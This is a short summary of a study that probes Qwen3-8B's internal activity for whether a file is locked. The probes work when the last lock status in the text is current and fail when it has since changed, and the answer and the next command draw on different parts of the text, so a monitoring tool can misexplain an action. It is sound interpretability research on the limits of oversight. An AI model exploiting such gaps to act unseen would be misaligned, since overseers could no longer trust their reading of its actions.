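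Mouseli and Moayedi trained probes to read from Qwen3-8B's internal activity whether a file was locked. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.97 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) when the last lock status in the text was still correct, but between 0.47 and 0.69 when the lock had since changed. The parts of the text that most affected the model's answer to a question about the lock also differed from the parts that most affected its next command. So a tool could correctly read what the model would answer and still give the wrong reason for what it did.
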